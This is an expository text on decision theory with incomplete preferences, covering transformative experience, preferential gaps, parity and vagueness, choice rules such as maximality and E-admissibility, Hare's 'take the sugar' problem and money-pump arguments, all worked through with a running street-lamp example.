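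A person may be unable to evaluate a feature even with a good description of it. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued this about what she calls transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent or gaining sight after being blind. She starts from Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who learns about colour in a black-and-white room but does not know what seeing colour is like. Someone deciding whether to have a child may be in a similar position. Paul argues that if what parenthood would feel like matters to her decision, and she can find that out only by becoming a parent, she cannot use the principles of rational choice to guide her decision.

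Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, agree that her position is unusual. She cannot yet grasp what the possible experiences are, which goes beyond being unsure which of them she will have. But they deny that this makes rational choice impossible. She can ask how someone just like her, but more aware, would evaluate the outcome. If she can assign probabilities to the possible answers, then in suitable conditions her present evaluation should be the average of those answers, weighted by their probabilities.

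Suppose a person expects that, after living with the unfamiliar feature, she will give it a weight of either 1 or −1, and she thinks these equally likely. The option (6, 10) would then be worth 16 or −4 to her, for an average of 6. A person who is indifferent to the feature also values the option at 6, and both would choose it over (5, 0). But only the first person would gain from learning her weight before choosing. She could then take (6, 10) if the weight was 1 and (5, 0) if it was −1, which would raise her average from 6 to 10.5.

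The method depends heavily on the probabilities. If the same person thinks a negative weight 60% likely, (6, 10) is worth only 4 on average, and she should choose (5, 0). Someone who has just heard of a feature may have no reason to prefer one of these estimates to the other. Steele and Stefánsson impose other conditions, including that the person already has the possible future evaluations in mind and expects no other change that would make her a worse judge. They acknowledge that their principle may rarely apply. Paul also points out that a transformative experience can change a person's preferences, so a parent's view may reflect a new taste as well as a better-informed judgement.

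Choices can sometimes reveal a person's attitude to consequences she cannot describe, and Karni and Vierø (2014) model people who assign utilities to such consequences. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson, someone prefers parenthood in every situation she can specify but still prefers to remain childless overall. Suppose parenthood is better by one unit of utility in those situations, and she gives a 10% probability to situations she cannot specify. Parenthood must then be worse by more than nine units in those other situations. Steele and Stefánsson concede that this is unlikely to impress Paul, because she wants to know what basis the person could have for such a number.

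### What a person may find on reflection

Once people learn about an unfamiliar feature and think about it, they may discover that it affects something they already value. Steele and Stefánsson recount that when Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, importing coal seemed to some a viable alternative, and the possible effect on the climate played no part in the decision. Scientists had discovered in the nineteenth century that human activity could change the climate, but this became relatively widely known only in the 1970s. People didn't need a new value to see that emissions mattered, because they already cared about the harm a changing climate could do. In the running example, suppose each unit of z turns out to destroy 0.4 units of x. A person who cares about z for no other reason then gives it a weight of −0.4, so the option (6, 10) is worth 2 to her and she prefers (5, 0).

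She may also find that the feature does not matter to her. One commenter on *Ontological Crisis in Humans* said he had no trouble eating apples after learning that they consist of atoms. Suppose he is choosing between two apples that taste the same and are equally nourishing but contain slightly different numbers of atoms. He understands the difference and, after thinking about it, gives it no weight. If one of the apples were slightly sweeter, he would take it.

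In other cases, the question stays open. Another commenter on the same post considers someone who wants to give everyone's views equal weight in a world where people can upload their minds to computers. If one person makes a thousand copies of herself, should each copy's views count as much as anyone else's, or should the copies share one person's weight? Knowing exactly how the copying works might not settle the question. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) observes that writers usually choose examples where it seems fairly obvious how humans would want to resolve the crisis. It also describes a scenario that its author does not know how he would want to resolve.

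Only the apple eater is indifferent, but none of these people would have expressed a preference if asked about the feature before they had heard of it. A planner who gives the feature zero weight at that stage is guessing that they will all turn out to be indifferent.

Reflection can also settle a choice while leaving the exact weight open. Suppose the resident learns that ultraviolet light harms moths. She decides that this is bad, but not exactly how bad, and her admissible weights narrow to the range from −0.6 to −0.2. The option (6, 10) is now worth between 0 and 4, so she now prefers (5, 0) at every admissible weight. Her preferences still have gaps, for instance between (5, 0) and (7, 5).

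### What silence shows

A lack of objections to a feature is strong evidence that nobody minds it only if people who minded would probably have objected.

Suppose the council thinks a resident is equally likely to mind the glare of the new lamps or not to mind it. If she minds, there is a 90% chance that she has noticed the glare, and an 80% chance that she complains once she has noticed it. The probability that a resident who minds stays silent is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. If people who do not mind never complain, Bayes' theorem implies that her silence lowers the probability that she minds from 50% to about 22%. For ultraviolet light, suppose there is only a 1% chance that she has heard of it, with the other figures unchanged. Someone who would mind if she knew is then silent 99.2% of the time, and her silence lowers the probability that she would mind from 50% to only 49.8%.

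The silence of a thousand residents may be no more informative, because their ignorance probably has a common cause. If nobody has told the public that the lamps emit ultraviolet light, all thousand are silent for the same reason. If instead each resident who would mind had an independent 0.8% chance of complaining, silence would be strong evidence that they would not all mind, since the probability of hearing no complaint if they all would is only about 0.03%.

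People also stay silent about things they know well and value highly. Nobody asks the council to protect the oxygen in the air, for example, because no plan has ever threatened it. Other people may stay silent because they have had no time to form a view, or because they do not expect anyone to listen. Silence is better evidence of indifference when people can perceive the feature, have lived with different levels of it and can complain easily. The brightness of ordinary street lamps probably meets these conditions.

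Even among informed people, "nobody minds" is ambiguous. It can mean that everyone gives the feature zero weight, or only that nobody has a settled objection to it. A resident who cannot decide how much ultraviolet light matters has no settled objection, and she may say nothing. Silence from informed people is therefore good evidence that they have no strong objections, but it does not distinguish indifference from a preferential gap.

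### What kind of gap remains

Suppose the resident has learned everything that seems relevant about ultraviolet light and still prefers neither lamp, even after one of them is slightly improved. Philosophers and economists disagree about the nature of this remaining gap in her preferences.

Sen calls incompleteness in a person's preferences tentative if the person regards the comparison as unfinished, and assertive if she thinks it cannot be made. The main argument for drawing this distinction is that she can act on the rankings she has without first deciding whether she will ever rank the remaining options. But she may be wrong about the gap, since she may later rank two options she insisted could not be ranked, or never reach a ranking she expected to reach.

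Chang proposes instead that such options are comparable, and calls the relation between them parity. Her best-known argument compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor. Chang then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last, that leads from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. She argues that such a small difference cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Yet neither seems more creative than the other, and making one of them slightly more creative would not change that, so they are not equal. The main objection is that the argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, although removing enough grains does.

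John Broome argued in 1997 that apparent gaps are cases of vagueness, like the question of whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Compare B = (5, 4) with (x, 0) while x rises gradually. At first B is better and in the end (x, 0) is better, with an unclear zone in between. Suppose that in the middle of this zone it is simply false that either is better. Since the zone has no sharp upper edge, there must be values of x near that edge for which it is false that B is better but indeterminate whether (x, 0) is. Broome thinks this combination impossible. If it is false that one option is better and not false that the other is, he argues, then the other *is* better. So either the zone has a sharp edge, which seems incredible, or it is vague throughout. (The running example does have sharp edges, at 1 and 9, but only because it fixes exact limits for w.)

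On a common account of vagueness, each admissible weight is one way of making "better" precise. Each weight ranks the two options, but different weights rank them differently. Many of Broome's critics reject his principle because the fact that B is definitely not better does not seem enough to make (x, 0) better. Chang objects instead that hard choices are unlike borderline cases of baldness, which we can settle by stipulation without seeming to lose anything. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) discusses Sartre's student, who must choose between fighting the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. Tossing a coin seems unfitting there, but would be fine for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona.

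Finally, the resident may have a complete ranking that she does not know. The best argument for this epistemic view is that it explains her answers to the small-improvement test without giving up completeness. Wang, who calls this a minority position, objects that Sartre's student would still face a hard choice even if he could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare. A defender can reply that the student might know all of this and still not know how much each consequence matters to him.

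But what would make −0.3 the resident's true weight rather than −0.31? If ultraviolet light matters to her only through its effects on things she already values, facts about those effects could settle the number. If she might also care about ultraviolet light for its own sake, it is hard to find anything in her past choices or thoughts that would settle it, because she has only just heard of it.

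The accounts make different predictions about what would happen if she went on thinking.

| Account | Effect of further reflection |
|---|---|
| Tentative incompleteness | May close the gap |
| Assertive incompleteness | Leaves the gap, if she is right that the options cannot be ranked |
| Parity | Leaves the gap, unless she commits herself to one option |
| Vagueness | Leaves the gap, unless she adopts a more precise standard |
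| Unknown ranking | Closes the gap if she can discover the ranking, and always in the same way |

If she does reach a preference, that is only weak evidence that she had it all along. Wang and Chang agree that people can often move from no preference to a preference by deliberating, without learning anything new. It would be more informative to know whether she would have reached the same preference by another route. Abul Naga and Papi (2019), in *Incomplete Preferences and Learning over a Finite Choice Set*, model the possible routes. A person starts with no ranking of n options and learns to rank more pairs over time, without ever reversing a ranking she has made. Under their axioms, she always ends with a complete ranking, but it can be any of the n! possible rankings (six for three options, 24 for four). Because the axioms guarantee a complete ranking, the result does not show that gaps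 in real people's preferences close. The model also keeps the set of options fixed, whereas learning of a new feature can divide old options and unsettle rankings that a person has already made.

### When the question shapes the answer

Many psychologists think people often construct a preference when someone asks for one, using whatever considerations the question brings to mind. The best-known evidence comes from experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971. Participants considered pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. Many chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. A standard explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize.

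Whether people want an unfamiliar experience or want to avoid it can depend on how they are asked about it. For *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* (2006), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked some students whether they would pay to hear their professor read poetry, and others whether they would attend if he paid them. When the students learned that the reading would be free, those who had been asked about paying were more willing to go than the others. The wording had apparently influenced whether they saw the reading as a treat or a chore.

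These findings do not show that people construct all their preferences. Few ways of asking a question could lead someone to prefer a painful injury to a pleasant meal, and an inconsistent answer may be a mistake about a preference they already have. The constructive view is most plausible where people have little experience to draw on, as with unfamiliar features.

Suppose a council asks a random half of its residents what they would pay for a lamp that emits ultraviolet light, and the other half what compensation they would want for accepting one. If the answers imply an average weight of 0.4 in one group and −0.3 in the other, the difference suggests that many residents had no settled view before the survey. If the council had asked only one version of the question, it would have recorded a single average and had no sign that the wording had produced it.

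## Choosing once when preferences are incomplete

A council may have to order its street lamps before residents have a settled view on ultraviolet light. The standard advice for choosing under uncertainty is to take the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. That calculation needs a single utility function, and no single function represents incomplete preferences. The standard theory therefore gives no advice to people who have them, as Bales, Cohen and Handfield observe in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*.

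### Preferences as agreement among utilities

Aumann's 1962 theory kept a single function but weakened the condition it must meet. If a person prefers one option to another, the function gives the preferred option a higher score, but a higher score doesn't always mean that she prefers that option. The scores for w = 0.3 tried earlier are an example. They also rank options that her preferences leave unranked, so they lose the information about where her preferences are incomplete.

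Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, avoid this loss by using many functions. They study preferences over lotteries, which yield prizes with known probabilities, and keep all the standard axioms except completeness. One of these is independence, which requires that a person who prefers one lottery to another still prefers it after both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportions. They show that, when the set of prizes is compact (closed and bounded, in simple cases), any such preferences can be represented by a set of utility functions. The person regards one lottery as at least as good as another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility under every function in the set.

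The admissible utilities of the running example form such a set. (The two approaches differ slightly when an option ties under some functions and wins under the rest. Dubra and colleagues count that option as preferred, but in the running example this is a gap.) Different sets can represent the same preferences. Here the earlier pair of scores, x − z and x + z, is enough, because every x + wz in between is a weighted average of the two.

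### Unsettled tastes and unsettled beliefs

A person may also fail to rank two options because she does not know what to believe. In *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012), Ok, Ortoleva and Riella distinguish indecisiveness in tastes from indecisiveness in beliefs. Someone with unsettled tastes assigns one probability to each event but has several utility functions. Someone with unsettled beliefs has one utility function but several probability distributions that seem reasonable to her. In Truman Bewley's 1986 model of unsettled beliefs, a person prefers one option to another only if its expected utility is higher under every distribution in her set.

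The two conditions can produce the same range of weights. Suppose a resident knows that each unit of z will either add one unit of x or destroy one, and she cares about z for no other reason. If p is the probability that z is helpful, the expected weight is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. If she considers every p from 0 to 1 reasonable, her weights run from −1 to 1. Her preferences between pairs (x, z) then have the same gaps as those of a resident who knows all the facts but can't decide how much z matters.

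An experiment on z could settle the first resident's weight. She could also buy an insurance contract that pays 20 units of x if z turns out to be harmful, which would make (6, 10) worth 16 to her either way. No contract could do the same for the second resident, because her uncertainty is not about an event that could trigger a payment.

Hill (2016) argues in *Incomplete preferences and confidence* that whether a person has a preference can also depend on the stakes. He imagines someone who has watched fifteen draws from an urn, nine of them black. She might accept a bet that wins $15 if the next ball is black and loses $10 if it is white, which is worth taking if the chance of black is above 40%. If the bet instead wins $1.5 million or loses $1 million, the break-even chance is still 40%, but she might have no settled preference. Bewley's model does not allow this combination. Hill suggests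 that a person has a preference only when her confidence in the relevant beliefs is high enough for the stakes. His model assumes that she is fully confident in her utilities, but something similar is plausible for tastes. A resident might be content to guess about a faint ultraviolet glow but unwilling to guess about a strong one.

Hill describes two strategies for someone who has to choose despite incomplete preferences. She can use only the beliefs she is confident enough in, like a government that bases its climate policy on scientific certainties alone. Or she can use all her beliefs, including hunches, like an entrepreneur who follows a gut feeling.

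### One menu, several rules

Choice rules for unsettled tastes differ in a similar way. Suppose a planner must choose a level of z between −10 and 10 on behalf of the unsettled person, and moving away from zero in either direction brings slightly more of the familiar benefit:

x = 5 + 0.1|z|.

The present state is (5, 0), and the two extremes are (6, 10) and (6, −10). For now, the planner cannot choose at random. Each option scores 5 + 0.1|z| + wz, where z is its second coordinate and w is the weight on z.

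A planner who gives z zero weight scores each option as 5 + 0.1|z|, which is highest at z = 10 and z = −10. A planner who averages the scores over all weights from −1 to 1, treating each as equally likely, reaches the same answer because the positive and negative weights cancel. Averaging over any other symmetric spread of weights also gives this answer.

*Maximality*, called undominated choice earlier, permits any option that no other option beats under every admissible weight. Since x rises by only a tenth of a unit for each unit of z, no level leads another in x by enough to beat it under every admissible weight, so maximality permits every level.

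*E-admissibility* permits an option only if it is best under at least one admissible weight. The best level is 10 when the weight is positive and −10 when it is negative, and the two tie when the weight is zero. E-admissibility therefore permits only these two extremes.

Under the *status-quo rule*, the planner may leave (5, 0) only for an option that ranks higher under every admissible utility. With the least favourable weight, moving to z gains 0.1|z| and loses |z|, so he stays at (5, 0).

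*Maximin* selects the option whose worst score is highest. The worst score at z is 5 − 0.9|z|, so the planner again stays at 0.

*Minimax regret* selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, where an option's regret at a given weight is the best score on the menu minus its own. Staying at 0 has a largest regret of 11, since it scores 5 and the best option scores 16 when w is 1 or −1. Choosing z = 10 has a regret of 20 when w = −1, because it then scores −4 and the opposite extreme scores 16. In general, the largest regret is 11 + 0.9|z|, which is smallest at 0.

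| Rule | Permitted levels of z |
|---|---|
| Zero weight | 10 or −10 |
| Average over a symmetric spread of weights | 10 or −10 |
| Maximality | Any level from −10 to 10 |
| E-admissibility | 10 or −10 |
| Status-quo rule | 0 |
| Maximin | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 0 |

A planner who follows E-admissibility knows that the person has no settled view of z, yet he chooses the same extremes as a planner who assumes she is indifferent to it. A planner who follows maximality may choose them too, if he uses the familiar benefit to pick among the permitted options. A planner who recognizes a preferential gap may therefore still act incautiously, depending on his choice rule.

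It also depends on the menu. If x were highest at z = 0 and fell towards the extremes, for example as 5 − 0.05z², a planner who gave z zero weight would keep z at 0, while E-admissibility would permit every level of z. The menu in the table is more troublesome because pursuing the familiar benefit pushes the unfamiliar feature to one end of its range.

### The case for and against each rule

Averaging is most attractive when the planner has evidence about the weight the person would adopt on reflection, as in the method of Steele and Stefánsson. Without such evidence, the symmetric spread of weights is his own assumption. Dropping the symmetry would not make him more cautious. If the average weight is 0.01, z = 10 scores 6.1 and z = −10 scores 5.9, so he chooses 10. If it is −0.01, he chooses −10. A change of 0.02 in his estimate therefore moves z by twenty units, and no value of the estimate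 would lead him to stay at 0.

Maximality respects every preference the person has and adds none. Bales and colleagues think it very plausible that, when outcomes are certain, a rational person must choose an option that is not worse than any other. They also cite Sen's argument that when values are incommensurate, there may be no option at least as good as all the others, but one can still look for an option that no other beats. The obvious objection is that maximality gives no guidance on this menu. Some rules are even more permissive, such as interval dominance, which *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) describes for sets of probabilities. Applied to scores, interval dominance is the comparison of whole ranges that earlier failed to rank (5.1, 4) above (5, 4), so it would permit either.

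The post *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* describes a stricter version, Bradley's strong maximality. It first removes every option the person likes less than another, and then every option she values equally with one already removed. Here the first step removes nothing, so the stricter rule changes nothing. The post also separates what a rule permits from what someone does. A mule that cannot compare hay with water may set off towards either. An observer can soon predict where it will end up, but both options were permissible at the start. This distinction is little help to a council deciding how much ultraviolet light to install. Maximality can also permit a series of trades that adds up to a loss, known as a money pump.

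E-admissibility ensures that at least one reasonable completion of the person's preferences ranks the chosen option first. On this menu, though, it forbids staying at 0 even though she prefers nothing else to it. An option can also be sensible even if it is certain not to turn out best. *Decision Making in the Face of Parity* (Schoenfield 2014) retells a case by Frank Jackson in which a child is extremely ill. One of pills B and C would cure the child completely and the other would kill, and nobody knows which. Pill A would cure the child but would probably cause a mild headache. The child should clearly have pill A. A defender of E-admissibility can reply that pill A is best on average, whereas staying at 0 is not best under any average of the weights from −1 to 1. The reply is correct, but it depends on there being no other admissible utilities.

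When outcomes are certain, the status-quo rule guarantees that the person never ends up with something that any admissible utility ranks below what she had. In Bewley's model, the rule explains why people stick with what they have. Mandler notes that the set of options a person prefers to her reference point has a kink there, so in trade she gives up a unit of one good only for a large amount of another. In the running example, she would want more than one unit of x to accept either one more unit of z or one unit less. Someone who put a settled positive or negative weight on z would gladly make one of these changes for nothing.

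This protection can leave the person worse off. If their true weight is 0.3, staying at (5, 0) forgoes four units compared with (6, 10). The rule also protects whatever level of z is already in place. If the present state were (6, 10), a move to (5, 0) would fail the same test, so the planner would leave z at its extreme even if z had got there by accident.

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* compares using maximin to playing a game against nature. If nature chooses the probabilities to minimize our expected gain, maximin is the best we can do. But nature is not usually an opponent, and Bales and colleagues call both maximin and its optimistic counterpart, maximax, absurdly extreme. Maximin would choose (5, 0) over (14.9, 10), whose score runs from 4.9 to 24.9, because the first option's worst case is better by 0.1. They add that in many real decisions every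 option has the same worst possible outcome, in which case maximin permits them all.

Maximin has another weakness, which the table does not show. Its choice can depend on which level of z the planner treats as neutral. Suppose the planner measures z from the top of its range, so that the score becomes x + w(z − 10). For any given weight, this subtracts the same amount from every option and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the worst scores change, and maximin now selects z = 10, where the score is 6 whatever the weight. It selected z = 0 earlier because the score at that level did not depend on w. The choice of neutral level matters a great deal for a feature such as temperature, which has no natural zero.

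Minimax regret avoids that problem, because subtracting the same amount from every option leaves regret unchanged. It also counts missed gains, which maximin ignores. However, minimax regret depends on options that the planner would never choose. Suppose the negative levels of z become unavailable. If w = 1, the regret at z is 11 − 1.1z, and if w = −1 it is 0.9z. The larger of the two is smallest at z = 5.5, where both equal 4.95. The planner had chosen 0 because the menu was symmetric, and removing levels he had already rejected moves his choice to 5.5.

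### Adding a coin flip

Now let the planner toss a fair coin and set z to 10 on heads and −10 on tails. The expected score is

½(6 + 10w) + ½(6 − 10w) = 6.

Every admissible utility gives the flip a score of 6 and staying a score of 5, so even a planner following the status-quo rule accepts the flip. Yet the person does not prefer either of its outcomes to staying. More extreme flips also score higher, since one between 5 and −5 scores only 5.5. The planner would therefore refuse to move z by a single unit in a known direction, but would accept a flip that sends it to one end of its range or the other.

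Maximin and minimax regret select the flip too. The flip's worst expected score is 6, compared with 5 for staying, and its largest regret is 10, compared with 11. Maximality now excludes staying, along with every other level of z within about 0.9 of zero. E-admissibility permits the flip, but only because it ties with the extremes when w is exactly zero. If an observer had recorded the same preferences with only the functions x − z and x + z, the flip would not be best under either, and E-admissibility would forbid it.

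Under the status-quo rule, the planner accepts the flip only when the probability of heads is between 45% and 55%. If the probability is 60%, the flip scores 6 + 2w, which ranges from 4 to 8, and the planner stays at 0.

Preferences of this kind are not always strange. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, describe a job offer with a choice of two packages. The plain package pays $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday. The mystery package gives an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. A person who values each extra dollar as much as the last, and each extra day as much as the last, would presumably choose the plain package, since it is better than the average on both counts. She may still have no preference between the plain package and either of the mystery package's two possible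 outcomes if that outcome were certain.

The sure option is preferred in this example, while the gamble is preferred in the running example. Both preferences violate Negative Dominance, a principle Lederman also discusses. It requires that anyone who prefers one gamble to another also prefer at least one outcome of the first to at least one outcome of the second. Francis and Gustafsson reject the principle as an "overall-ranking fetish". On their view, a person should care about the considerations that make outcomes better or worse, such as pay and holiday, and these can give her reason to prefer a gamble even when she cannot rank its outcomes. In the running example, the flip offers more of the familiar benefit and leaves the average level of z unchanged.

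The flip causes unease because the person ends up with one of the outcomes, not their average. If the coin lands heads, she has (6, 10), and she has no preference between that and what she had before.

### Taking the sugar

*Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) raised a closely related problem by comparing two gambles. In a version from Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder*, someone has no settled preference between vouchers for a skiing holiday and a beach holiday, and adding $20 to either does not settle it. A coin toss determines which voucher goes into a larger box and which into a regular box, and she cannot see inside. Someone else then adds $20 to the larger box. The problem is whether she is rationally required to take the larger box.

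The running example has the same structure if the boxes contain the following options.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | (6, 10) | (6, −10) |
| Regular box | (5, −10) | (5, 10) |

Every admissible utility function gives the larger box an expected score of 6 and the regular box 5. But if she could look inside, she would have no preference between the contents, whichever way the coin had landed.

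Hare gives arguments on both sides. The extra money is a reason to take the box that has it, and she knows of no reason to take the other. He also imagines a game with only one box, containing one of the two prizes, which she may take with or without the money. She should obviously take the money, and each outcome is as likely as in the two-box game. The opposing argument is that she knows she would not prefer the box with the extra money if she had full information, and it seems permissible to defer to her better-informed self. Hare leans towards taking the money. His theory, prospectism, permits an action if and only if it maximizes expected utility under some completion of the person's preferences, which is E-admissibility applied to gambles.

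Schoenfield argues that the person may take either box. In her example, a donor has no settled preference between funding meals for the homeless and starting an arts programme in a school. The office for one lies to the east and the office for the other to the west, but he has forgotten which is which. If he drives east, he can also give a traveller a lift. Going east has the higher expected value on every admissible utility, yet he is certain that its outcome will be no better than that of going west. Schoenfield holds that nobody can be required to choose an option they are certain will turn out no better than the alternative. She argues that we care about expected value only because we care about value. If kale is no healthier than spinach and spinach no healthier than kale, a doctor who recommends one over the other is asking for more than health requires. Schoenfield concludes that agreement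 among all the utilities does not settle what a person ought to do, and that decision theory needs a different approach if some options are on a par.

Bales and colleagues defend a similar principle, Competitiveness: an action is permissible if, in every possible state of the world, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. Against the argument from the extra money, they describe another pair of boxes. Each box contains a voucher, one for a suit shop and the other for a casual clothes shop, and the right box also contains a dollar. If a coin lands heads, the right box has the suit-shop voucher, the left has the casual one, and each box also contains a suit. If it lands tails, the vouchers are swapped and there are no suits. The chooser would very much like to have both a suit and casual clothes, so he should take the left box, which gives him both if the coin lands heads. Counting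 the items separately wrongly favors the right box, because the chances of getting each voucher and a suit are the same with either box and only the right one has the dollar.

This is a good objection to counting reasons one at a time, but not to using a set of utility functions, because those functions can include the extra value of owning both kinds of clothes. The features in the running example don't interact this way, so counting reasons separately gives the right totals there.

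Bales and colleagues' reply to the one-box argument seems stronger. With one box, taking the money gives a better result whichever prize is inside, whatever the odds. If a die determines the contents and the skiing voucher goes into the box only on a six, the chooser should still take the money. But if the same die determines the contents of two boxes, and the skiing voucher goes into the larger one only on a six, prospectism no longer requires her to take the larger box. That requirement depended on balanced odds, just as the planner's flip depends on a nearly fair coin.

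On the other side, Doody reports that Ralf Bader (2018) uses stochastic dominance to defend taking the larger box. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good, and for some outcome a higher chance. Each box gives a 50% chance of something at least as good as the skiing holiday, and the same chance of something at least as good as the beach holiday. Only the larger box gives any chance of something at least as good as either holiday with $20 added.

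Bader's argument does not extend to the planner's flip. Staying at (5, 0) guarantees an outcome at least as good as (5, 0), and neither outcome of the flip is at least as good. A person could therefore take Hare's larger box and still consistently refuse the flip. It would take a stronger principle to require her to accept it, for example that she must follow her admissible utilities whenever they all agree.

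Francis and Gustafsson also defend stochastic dominance. They first answer the argument that a person may defer to her better-informed self. Suppose one bet pays a slightly better prize on heads and another pays it on tails. She knows she will prefer one of the bets once the coin has landed, but she should be indifferent between them now. So she should not copy every attitude she knows she would have with full information.

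Their own argument uses an apple, an orange and some poison. They assume that a person does not mind which side of a fair coin brings the apple and which the poison, and the same for the orange and the poison. Suppose three equally likely states bring her an apple, an orange and poison, in that order. She does not mind if the apple and the poison swap places, then the poison and the orange, then the poison and the apple. The order is now orange, apple, poison. The third state brings poison, as it did at the start, so she can ignore it, and she must not mind which side of a coin brings the apple and which the orange. By the same reasoning, she should not mind which holiday is in which box, so an extra $20 in one box makes it the better choice.

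The argument assumes transitivity and the sure-thing principle, which says that a person may ignore states in which two gambles give the same result. Doody shows that this style of reasoning has an awkward consequence. Suppose she can pay $2.50 to be sure of the larger box, which leaves her with a holiday and $17.50. Or she can roll a die and take the regular box on a one and the larger box, with the full $20, on any other number. Rolling the die leaves her $2.50 better off five times in six. The other time it gives her only a holiday, but she does not prefer what paying would have given her. Yet if she values money linearly and separately from the holidays, paying has the higher expected utility on every admissible utility function, since the die yields only $16.67 on average. Doody derives the same verdict without assuming that prospects alone determine what is rational. He thinks the most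 promising responses, neither of them comfortable, are to accept the verdict or to give up transitivity.

### When both extremes might be bad

The planner's flip raises a problem that Hare's boxes do not. Under every function x + wz, if z = 10 is good, then z = −10 is equally bad, so the two cancel out in a fair flip. But a person who is unsure about z might also think it possible that a large change in either direction would be bad, as represented by the function x − |z|.

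Adding x − |z| to the admissible utilities leaves all her preferences between sure options unchanged, because a preferred option's lead in x is always greater than the distance between z and z′, and |z| and |z′| never differ by more than that distance. But the new function scores the flip at 6 − 10, or −4, and staying at 5. The admissible utilities no longer all rank the flip above staying, and the planner remains at 0 under both the status-quo rule and maximin.

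The other rules respond differently. Maximality still permits every level of z and the flip. E-admissibility still permits the extremes and the flip, but now also permits 0, which is best under the new function. A planner who averages will stay at 0 if he gives x − |z| a probability above 10% and spreads the rest symmetrically over the weights. Aversion to uncertainty about w alone would not have stopped him from tossing the coin, because the flip scores 6 at every weight. Minimax regret still selects the flip. The flip's regret under the new function is 9, so its largest regret remains 10, and the largest regret from staying remains 11.

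Hare's problem also remains. Under x − |z|, the larger box has an expected score of −4 and the regular box −5, so the larger box still has the higher expected score under every admissible utility.

Two people can therefore make the same choices among sure options but disagree about the coin, because x − |z| is admissible for one and not for the other. The small-improvement test and the lists of amounts in the elicitation experiments would not distinguish them if every option were certain. An observer would have to ask someone about the gamble itself to find out whether the planner may toss the coin on her behalf.

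## Choosing repeatedly when preferences are incomplete

Swapping one option for another across a preferential gap may be harmless, but several such swaps can add up to a sure loss. Suppose the unsettled person in the running example holds (5, 0). Someone offers her (4.8, 3) for it, and then (4.6, 0) for (4.8, 3).

The first swap changes her score by −0.2 + 3w, which can be anything from −3.2 to 2.8, so she has no preference about making it. The second changes her score by −0.2 − 3w, which has the same range, so she has no preference about that one either. But together the swaps lower her score by 0.4 at every weight, because they return the unfamiliar feature to its original level and leave her with 0.4 fewer units of the familiar benefit. Twelve rounds of similar offers would take her from 5 units to 0.2.

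A person with w = 0 refuses the first swap, because she would lose 0.2 units and gain nothing she values. Any other settled weight would also keep her from making both swaps, because moving to (4.8, 3) is an improvement only if w is above 1/15, and moving on to (4.6, 0) is an improvement only if w is below −1/15. A person with no settled weight can find an admissible weight that favours each swap, but no single weight favours both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls such cases dynamic choice problems, in which a series of choices serves a person's concerns badly although each choice seems to serve them well.

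### Why ties are safe and gaps are not

The opening example shows why Mandler uses sequences of trades, rather than single choices, to separate indifference from incomplete preference. On his definition, indifferent options compare in the same way with everything, so trading between them can't leave a person with something she likes less than what she started with. Suppose she trades A for B and then B for C, is indifferent each time, but prefers A to C. Because B and C compare in the same way with A, she must also prefer A to B. But A and B compare in the same way with everything, so she must then prefer A to itself, which is impossible. The same reasoning works for a chain of any length.

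For a related reason, every gap in transitive preferences can lead to a loss if the wrong third option becomes available. Suppose someone leaves A and B unranked but isn't indifferent between them. Some third option must then compare differently with each. Say she prefers A to C but does not prefer B to C. She can't prefer C to B, because transitivity would then make her prefer A to B. So B and C are also unranked, and she may trade A for B and then B for C, which she considers worse than A. The other ways a third option can compare differently with A and B produce similar chains.

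A planner acting for a person who is indifferent between options can swap them as often as he likes without keeping a record of past swaps. If he does the same for someone whose preferences are incomplete, he may harm her through a series of swaps that each looked acceptable.

### Money pumps

The opening pair of offers is a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson defines a money-pump argument for a requirement of rationality as an attempt to show that an otherwise rational person who violates the requirement would, in some possible situation, pay for something she could have kept for free. She must also know in advance what choices she will face. Without that knowledge, the loss would be weak evidence about her preferences, since anyone can lose money through surprise offers.

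Gustafsson distinguishes forcing from non-forcing pumps. In a forcing pump, rationality requires the person to go along with the exploitation at every step. In a non-forcing pump, going along is never irrational, but at some step she could also rationally refuse. The swaps from (5, 0) to (4.6, 0) are a non-forcing pump, because she could stop at (4.8, 3). The exploiter would then have given up (4.8, 3) for (5, 0), a trade he may not have wanted, and she would be no worse off by her own preferences.

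Gaps in preference matter here only because making one option slightly better or worse does not settle which is preferred. Gustafsson points out that relabelling all the ties in someone's complete preferences as gaps would make her no easier to exploit.

Gustafsson argues that the mere possibility of a loss shows that her preferences are irrational. He starts from the idea that giving up 0.4 units for nothing is irrational, so at least one of the choices that led to it must be. He assumes that she should consider only the options still available, which he calls decision-tree separability. By the time she moves from (4.8, 3) to (4.6, 0), she can no longer choose (5, 0), and she has no preference between the two options that remain, so that move is not irrational. The mistake must therefore be giving up (5, 0). He also assumes that whether a choice is rational does not depend on what she in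 fact does later, so giving up (5, 0) is irrational even if she would have stopped at (4.8, 3).

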